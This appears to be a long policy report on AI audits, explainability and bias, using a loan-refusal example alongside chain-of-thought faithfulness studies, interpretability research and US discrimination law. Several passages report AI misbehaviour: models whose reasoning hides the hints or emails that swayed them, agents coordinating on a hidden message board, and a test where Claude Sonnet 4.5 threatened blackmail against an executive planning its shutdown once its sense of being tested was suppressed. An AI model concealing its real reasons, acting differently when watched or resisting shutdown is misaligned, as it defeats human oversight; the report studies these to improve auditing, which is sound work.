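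The bill's existing rules are weaker. A developer may not hire an annual auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or make payment depend on the result. But it can decline to rehire an auditor it found too strict, which has much the same effect. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, although their fees would come from it, and leaves the details to regulations on conflicts and funding. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist and what threatens their independence. The office could report, say, that one IVO earned most of its income from one client, but it could not make anyone fix this. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, possibly before the department had licensed any IVOs.

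A cooling-off period would stop an assessor from taking a job with a developer for a set time after assessing it. Without one, an assessor hoping for a much larger salary at the developer could write a softer report, even if the assessment fee came from a pool. The bill's provisions on IVOs do not set such a period, though the regulations could. But few people can do this work, and a long ban would deter some of them. A two-year ban for the person who signs the report and a shorter one for junior staff would be a reasonable compromise.

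Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer all year instead of visiting after an accident. American bank regulators already keep examiners inside the largest banks. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises to reconstruct events that had built up over weeks. An embedded team with access to internal messages might have learned of the agents' message board in late May, when OpenAI's own staff first noticed it. But embedded evaluators may come to think like their hosts. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators may help, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest. Preventing the developer from choosing or removing the evaluators would matter more.

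Employees will often be the first to know of a danger, however audits are arranged. California's SB 53 protects workers responsible for managing severe risks if they report a danger to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for anyone, including a developer's employees, to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. But its sponsors dropped the whistleblower protection that was in their June draft, so the bill would not stop a developer from firing an employee who used the channel.

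## Can anyone explain why a model does what it does?

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," Nat Purser told AP in December 2026. Her employer, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for compulsory audits, so she has a stake in the claim, but experiments largely support it.

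The question is hard to answer partly because people use "explanation" to mean different things. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans and refuses Ruth's application to borrow $20,000. Ruth wants a reason she can check or act on, such as "too much existing debt". The bank may also have the reasoning the model wrote out before it answered. An engineer might want a causal account of which internal computations produced the refusal and what change to them would have reversed it. The bank can have any one of these explanations without the others.

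### The reason in the refusal letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles Ruth to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank cannot just write that she fell short of its qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the bank considered, but the bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A reason as brief as "length of residence" can be enough.

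The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, the bureau's summary lists changes on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. It lists no changes to refusal notices, so lenders still appear to have a duty to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

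An old-fashioned scorecard awards points for each factor, so the bank can find its reasons by looking for the factors on which Ruth fell furthest short. Under the commentary, the bank may compare her either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and in this invented example the choice changes which reasons it finds.

| Factor | Ruth's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
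|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Payment history | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 55 | 60 |

Ruth's largest shortfall is on debt (30 points) when she is compared with all applicants, but on payment history (25 points) when she is compared with those who barely passed. A letter citing either reason would be accurate, but which problem she tried to fix would depend on the letter she got.

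Many newer models don't award separate points for each factor, so engineers estimate how much an input mattered by changing it and running the model again. If the model refuses Ruth but approves her with a typical applicant's debt, her debt mattered. This method fails when either of two inputs is enough for a refusal. Suppose the model refuses anyone with either high debt or a recent missed payment, and Ruth has both. Changing only one of them leaves the refusal in place, so each input scores zero, although together they account for the whole decision.

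A common fix is the Shapley value, from game theory. Engineers start with an applicant who has neither problem and would get the loan, then add Ruth's problems one at a time, in every order. Whichever problem comes first causes the refusal, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores one half. That divides the blame fairly, but it doesn't mean that paying off her debt would take Ruth halfway to a loan, because her other problem would still get her refused.

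Language models are even harder to explain, because the input might be thousands of words of payslips, bank statements and emails. If an engineer deletes a phrase to test its effect, the edited text may be unlike anything in the model's training, and the model's response may reveal little about the original decision. Even an accurate score of how much each input mattered doesn't explain what the model did with it.

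The frontier statutes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, don't help Ruth because they require documents about catastrophic risks, not individual decisions. If her bank used a frontier model, she could read about whether it might help someone build weapons but learn nothing about her loan. Accurate refusal letters, meanwhile, would not show whether the model might break out of a test. Neither kind of law requires a causal account of what happened inside the model.

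### The model's own account

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with an AI agent that opens Ruth's file, writes out its reasoning and recommends refusing her loan. The file contains an email from the branch manager saying that the branch has lent enough this month. The agent's written reasoning mentions only Ruth's debts.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this as information passing from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. The reasoning must determine the answer, and it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer. If a manager's email in the prompt changed an agent's recommendation but the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning fails the second requirement, however sensible it sounds.

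Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of faithfulness in 2025. They asked each model multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a snippet of leaked grading code. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so readers could not treat length as a sign of faithfulness. Newer models have since replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

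Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

| Test | Model | Hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young, 2026 | All 12 models together | 69.7% |
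| Young, 2026 | Lowest and highest of the 12 | 39.7% and 89.9% |

These figures may not show progress, because DeepSeek-R1 appears in both tests and its score nearly doubled. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have been updated. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about a project at Redwood Research, points to another cause. Researchers use a second model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. When the project tested two judges on the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, the rate of acknowledgment was close to Anthropic's original figure with the older judge and far higher with the newer one. There is no agreed set of correct judgments to show which judge was right.

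Anthropic had said in documents accompanying some newer models that the hint test no longer worked because those models hardly used the hints. The Redwood project tested 30 models and found that they still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. They may have mentioned the hints more often than the test found, because OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which could have left the hints out. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the human author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

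The agent in Ruth's case would read the manager's email in a file it had opened, not in a user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that difference on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave each model identical text about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or through a tool such as an email search. When the text came through the tool, every model less often stated in its reasoning that it had decided to follow the preference. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

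If an agent follows such a cue in half of its cases, and its reasoning records this in 20% of those, the cue influences 40% of all cases without a record (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). The experiment used political and ethical preferences, so nobody should apply its percentages to lending. But it gives a bank good reason to test its agent with planted emails and to keep irrelevant emails out of the file.

Ruth is worse off than the bank because her letter would probably draw on the model's final answer. Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Searching for keywords is crude, but it is very unlikely to produce such a large gap by accident.

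Written reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. A model may need no written reasoning to refuse a routine loan, but an agent planning a long cyberattack may need to write its plan down. That would explain why OpenAI expects that monitoring could have caught the Hugging Face attack early.

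The bank could check by editing the agent's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a paper from September 2026, inserts errors into a model's reasoning and measures their effect on what follows. The bank could similarly change "debts of $30,000" to "debts of $3,000" and let the agent continue. If the agent still refused Ruth without correcting the figure, its stated reason probably didn't cause the refusal.

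Newer models won't necessarily be easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Finding the causes inside

Researchers can bypass the written account and examine the numbers a model computes. A simple way to do this is to train a probe, a small program that learns which patterns in those numbers go with which behaviour. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding that probes predicted whether a model would use a hint at least as well as a monitor that read its full reasoning. A probe only finds a correlation, so to establish a cause, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the behaviour changes too.

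Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each fragment of text. The team wanted to know which words a vector was disposing the model to say, either immediately or later. They measured how a tiny change in the vector would alter the model's final layer, then averaged that effect over 1,000 prompts. In symbols:

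J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The vector is h, and J is a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, that converts small changes at one layer into their average effect at the end of the model. Applying J to a vector, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words. The effect is averaged across prompts because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with its use of that concept in one sentence.

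The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears on the list partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all at once.

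The team also tested whether these patterns had a special role. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each item into the part that the word patterns could reproduce and the remainder. Before the model answered, they replaced one of these parts with the same part of another item's representation. The word-pattern part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it alone moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

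This is much stronger evidence than a model's own account, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed. In Ruth's case, an investigator could look for the pattern for a word such as "quota" as the agent read the manager's email, then suppress that pattern and run the decision again to see whether the refusal depended on it.

The method might still miss the real reason. The basic version finds only concepts that the model stores as single fragments of text, so it could overlook "debt-to-income ratio". The patterns accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage about as well as before. A loan refusal might resemble those easier tasks, and its cause could then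 lie outside the activity that the method can read.

Anthropic did this work on its own models and advertises it as a safety tool. However, it invited outside commentary, and Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Is a good test record enough?

Some people would bar AI systems from high-stakes uses such as lending, medicine and policing if nobody can explain the systems' decisions. Their best argument is that people need explanations to correct mistakes. If a bank tells a loan applicant that it rejected her because she missed a payment in March, and she didn't, she can send proof. If the bank can say only that its model is usually right, she has no specific claim to dispute.

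Requiring explanations may make a lender's initial decisions less accurate, but explanations can also help people overturn mistakes. Imagine 100,000 loan applicants who would all repay. A simple scorecard wrongly refuses 8,000 of them, and an unexplained model wrongly refuses 5,000. Barring the model would mean 3,000 more wrongful refusals. But if the scorecard's reasons let half of the people it wrongly refused win on appeal, only 4,000 would still be without a loan, fewer than with the model. The comparison depends on how many people appeal and how often those appeals succeed, and a bank could measure both.

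A general bar would also need to define explanation. Every chatbot would pass if a fluent paragraph counted. Requiring a complete causal account would exclude every current frontier model, and probably human loan officers too, since people can also sincerely give reasons that were not the actual causes of their decisions.

People who care more about reliability than explanation often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. Trials showed that such drugs worked, and patients were better off than if regulators had waited for a theory.

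The comparison works fairly well for loans, because a bank makes many similar decisions and can see which borrowers repay. But a bank that refuses Ruth never learns whether she would have repaid. It would have to approve a small random sample of the people its model rejects to find out how often those rejections are wrong.

The medical comparison is much weaker for catastrophic risks. A tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a million runs. Break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's tests, and at that rate a trial of 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of finding none.

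Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. A perfect score on that test would therefore have been poor evidence of how the model would act when nothing suggested a test. Internal explanations can show when a test result is untrustworthy, even if they cannot explain everything the model does.

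Lenders have little need to choose between the two positions. The bank could use a language model to extract figures from Ruth's documents and let a tested scorecard make the decision. Ruth could then check the figures, and the bank could give reasons it knew were true. It might lose some accuracy, but the law already requires it to give specific reasons, however accurate its model is.

### Hiding the reasoning from rivals

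Competition gives developers a reason to hide the reasoning that reviewers want to read, because rivals that use distillation can learn more from a model's full reasoning than from its answers alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block attempts to recover it, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that people copying its models now obtain 90–99% less data because of its measures. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. Both companies benefit from making their defences sound strong, though Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways round them.

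Rivals trying to copy a model can also train on an agent's actions, such as the files it edits and the tests it runs, most of which customers can still see. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically, even though the text did not have to match the original reasoning. Such reconstructions are good enough for copying a model, but researchers can't use them to find out what the original model wrote.

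Hiding the reasoning therefore hurts honest outsiders in a way it doesn't hurt copiers. The Redwood project could not directly compare newer closed models with older ones, because it had only summaries of the newer models' reasoning. If Ruth's bank rented a closed model, it would have to tell her accurately which factors it considered, but it could not check the developer's summary against the original reasoning.

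There is a reasonable safety argument for hiding a model's written reasoning from customers. If everyone could read it, the developer would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looked polite and sensible, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misconduct. But this argument doesn't justify hiding the raw text from auditors.

Competition could also lead to models whose reasoning not even their developers can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about a design that does more of its work internally. They worried less about that model than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.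 If the less readable design is cheaper to run, a company that avoids it alone will have higher costs than its competitors, which is a good argument for a common rule.

### What confidential access would solve

A developer could show auditors the full reasoning on its own computers, under a duty of secrecy, without giving it to competitors. Young's whole experiment took 41,832 runs, whereas Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to a single copying campaign, about 300 times as many. An auditor could therefore learn a lot from a sample too small to be much use for copying. A few pages of reasoning might still reveal a valuable technique, so it would be fair for the developer to limit what auditors could take away.

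An auditor would need to plant hints in prompts, run the model again and compare its raw reasoning with the summary that customers see. To test what caused a behavior, the auditor would also need to alter the model's internal activity, either directly or through tools that the developer operated under supervision. A rule that promised only "access to relevant records" might not allow any of this. These tests would also be impossible if the developer could no longer run the model, a problem METR and Redwood had when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

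Two judges can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it is faithful, and the public cannot settle the dispute if the transcript is secret. Even if the transcripts stay private, auditors should publish their test questions, their instructions to the judge and their error rates, and should have more than one judge score a sample.

Confidential access would not give Ruth her explanation, because the auditor would study the model in general and not her application. But if the auditor found that 12% of test refusals depended on a factor missing from the summary, her bank would know it could not safely copy the summary into its letters.

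## How are AI systems biased, and what can rules do about it?

An auditor checking Ruth's bank might find that its model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Ruth could not learn this from her refusal letter, even if it was accurate, because the pattern appears only across many applicants.

Bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or points of view. A lender's or employer's model can treat groups unequally. A chatbot can lean towards one side of a political argument. A government can force developers to build its version of events into their models' answers. Civil rights law covers much of the unequal treatment of groups. No general American statute requires a chatbot to be politically balanced, and such a statute would probably conflict with the First Amendment.

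### Where bias comes from

Training data is the most familiar source of bias in AI systems. If a company has hired mostly men for twenty years, a model trained to find people who resemble its past hires will probably prefer men. Deleting each applicant's sex may not help, because the model can infer it from a proxy, a detail associated with sex, such as attendance at a women's college. Political slant can arise in the same way. If one side has written most of the training text on a subject, its assumptions will shape the text the model is most likely to produce.

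Feedback during later training can add a bias that the data lacked. People who score a model's answers may prefer opinions they share, and the developer then adjusts the model towards those opinions. A developer that tries to correct a bias can also overcorrect.

The instructions given to a model can also lead to bias. An employer might tell a model to accept only the top 10% of applicants and to look for people who fit the company's culture, which leaves it plenty of room to rely on stereotypes. Even fair scores can lead to unfair decisions if managers overrule them more readily for some applicants than for others.

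A state can impose a slant at any of these points, by restricting the text that developers may use, requiring them to reward approved answers, or ordering them to filter what users see. An American company that downloads a Chinese model gets any slant in the weights, but not a filter that runs on the developer's website.

### Why fairness has no single measure

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. Three measures describe how well it does:

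- Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the model flags anyway.

The next table applies the model to two invented groups with different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
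| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 |
| True positive rate | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the model flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

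Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the identity behind this result. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision (its formal name is positive predictive value), and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it reads:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The identity follows from counting. If a share p of a group reoffends, the model correctly flags p × TPR of the whole group. For each correct flag it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one wrong flag for every four correct ones when precision (PPV) is 0.8. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by the share who don't reoffend, 1−p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model with equal precision in both cannot also have equal true and false positive rates.

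Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both races. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If high scores had been equally precise for both races and the tool had identified the same share of reoffenders in each group, that difference alone would have made black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool also identified a larger share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

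A regulator who only orders a model to be "fair" therefore leaves the hard decision about what "fair" means to somebody else. In the invented example, the regulator could require equal error rates instead of equal precision. If the model flagged 80% of the people who reoffend and 10% of those who don't in both groups, one in nine flags would be wrong in group A and one in three in group B. Or the regulator could require the model to flag the same number of people in each group. If that number were 350, at least 150 of the flags in group B would be wrong, because only 200 people there reoffend.

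The right measure depends on how much harm a mistake does and to whom. A false positive can keep a harmless person in jail, so a court has good reason to care about false positive rates. Chouldechova finds flagging groups at equal rates hard to justify for predicting crime but thinks it can suit hiring or university admissions. The regulator also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, which groups to compare and whether to trust the recorded outcomes. Police do not catch everyone who reoffends, and if they watch one group more closely, its measured reoffending rate will be too high compared with other groups' rates.

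### What tests of language models have found

Researchers usually test hiring models by sending them identical applications under different names. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal PNAS Nexus, gave several models about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly varied qualifications and names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored black men lower than comparable white men. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points.

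Karvonen and Marks (2025) reached a different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Marks works at Anthropic, and they tested one of its models along with models from OpenAI, Google and others. In a simple test, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, models recommended interviews for black applicants more often than for white ones, and for women more often than for men, with gaps of up to 12%.

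The two experiments used different prompts and mostly different models, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that an employer can't rely on a developer's general assurance that a model is unbiased, or assume it knows which group the bias would hurt. The employer has to test the model with the instructions it will actually use. The models in both studies are now old, but that conclusion doesn't depend on their scores.

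Karvonen and Marks also found that the bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. They reduced it by finding the internal patterns associated with race and sex and neutralising them, which kept the gaps below 2.5%. An employer that rents a closed model usually can't do this and would need the developer's help.

Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about which answers are neutral. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, rather than defining neutrality themselves. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral,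 people perceived less slant.

That is good evidence of how the answers looked to Americans, but an answer that looks slanted may still be true. If most people were wrong about a fact, an accurate model would seem biased to them. The experiment was also limited to single answers, so it can't show whether months of conversation with a model would change anyone's vote.

The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, has looked for slant imposed by China. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI chose which narratives to test and is part of a government that is competing with China, so independent researchers should repeat the work with their own questions. Such a test would also be more informative if it measured how often American models repeated misleading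 claims by the American government.

### What disparate-impact law requires

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer intends to treat a group differently, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice burdens a group without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that an employer had broken the Civil Rights Act by requiring a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants.

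Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the employment part of the Act, in 1991. A case now has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

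Suppose a screening model passes 30% of men and 18% of women. The employer might show that the model's scores predict performance at work. The applicant's expert could reply with a retrained version that predicts performance just as well and passes 27% of women. If the court gives the expert enough access, AI could make this third step easier than it was for written exams, because engineers can produce and compare many versions of a model.

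In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped disparate-impact investigations. It adds that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

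Credit regulators went further and changed a binding rule. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that Regulation B, the rule behind Ruth's refusal letter, has expressly excluded disparate impact since 21 July. Under the rule, an unjustified gap between groups no longer counts as discrimination in itself.

On 9 June, the Justice Department offered a legal argument for the retreat. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they punish unequal results regardless of the employer's likely intent. The opinion would let an employer justify a practice by showing that it was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any model that predicted performance slightly better than chance might pass that test, even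 if it excluded many capable people.

The opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that Illinois makes employers liable for discriminatory AI outputs and that California has applied its employment discrimination law to AI. The federal retreat therefore leaves much of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits.

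### The case against Workday

The most important of these lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. A ruling against Workday could affect very many applicants, whereas a case against one employer would usually concern only that employer's decisions.

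Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because employers might have given Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make the company their agent. The degree of automation was important to that ruling, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports, so disparate impact became central to the case.

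In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to go ahead as a collective action, which applicants can choose to join. The group could include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law as Workday does, so an appeal could remove one of the largest parts of the case.

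On 22 June, Lin also let most of the California and disability claims proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs say Workday's tools rely on proxies for disability, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. Workday denies this, saying that its software looks only at qualifications, that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its customers control their own hiring.

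Workday says it does not train its tools to use race, age or disability. That doesn't fully answer the claim about proxies, because a model can penalise a career gap without any information about the illness that caused it. Mobley's rejections don't prove discrimination either, since he may have applied for very competitive jobs. The court has not yet decided whether the software caused any disparity. To decide that, it would need to know how the software scored comparable applicants and how much those scores influenced employers.

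The case also shows how quickly federal policy changed. The EEOC supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing its own guidance on testing AI hiring tools. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado tried to prevent AI discrimination before applicants had to sue. Its 2024 AI Act, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, would have required employers and others to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Before and during a system's use, they would also have had to carry out impact assessments, which examine how it might harm people. After xAI challenged the law, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

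On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes duties to document systems and tell people about them, and rights for the people affected. It warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it no longer requires impact assessments.

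Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time". Supporters of the change can reasonably say that a vague duty of care would have been expensive to satisfy, especially for a small business that bought its software from someone else. The new law is much clearer about what a company has to do.

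But notice is a weak remedy for bias between groups. A woman who learns that software influenced her rejection may be able to correct a wrong fact about herself, but she won't learn from the notice that the software rejects equally qualified women twice as often as men. Finding that out requires comparing thousands of decisions, and Colorado has removed the duty that would have made companies do this routinely. The state could restore much of the lost protection by requiring large users to publish selection rates and error rates by group, without dictating what the rates should be.

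### The FTC's theory of accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has raised the opposite worry, that state laws against discrimination make AI less truthful. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the President had ordered it to produce. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

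The FTC argues that a company misleads customers if it implies that its model gives the best answer it can but secretly trains the model to pursue an ideological goal. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception under this theory. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says a company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, but the notice would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect.

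This principle is sensible when a company really is hiding a political aim. Mondaq reports that the statement cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. If that is roughly right, few users would notice a slant on their own.

The FTC also applies the principle to state law. It argues that a law like Colorado's could push a developer to alter accurate answers to avoid liability for unequal results, and that federal law would override a state rule that required deception. The agency says the concern remains even after Colorado rewrote its law, because developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

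Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often sceptical of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. A company that adjusted its hiring model to reduce bias could usually comply with both laws by telling customers what it had done. The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of federal law, but no court has accepted that argument for AI.

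The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's assumption that correcting bias makes a model less accurate. The center, which represents low-income consumers, is right in many cases. If a hiring model marks down everyone with a career gap, but those applicants do the job just as well, removing the penalty makes the model both fairer and more accurate. In other cases the FTC is right, because forcing equal results on groups with different base rates can make predictions worse. A company can find out which kind of case it has only by testing its model.

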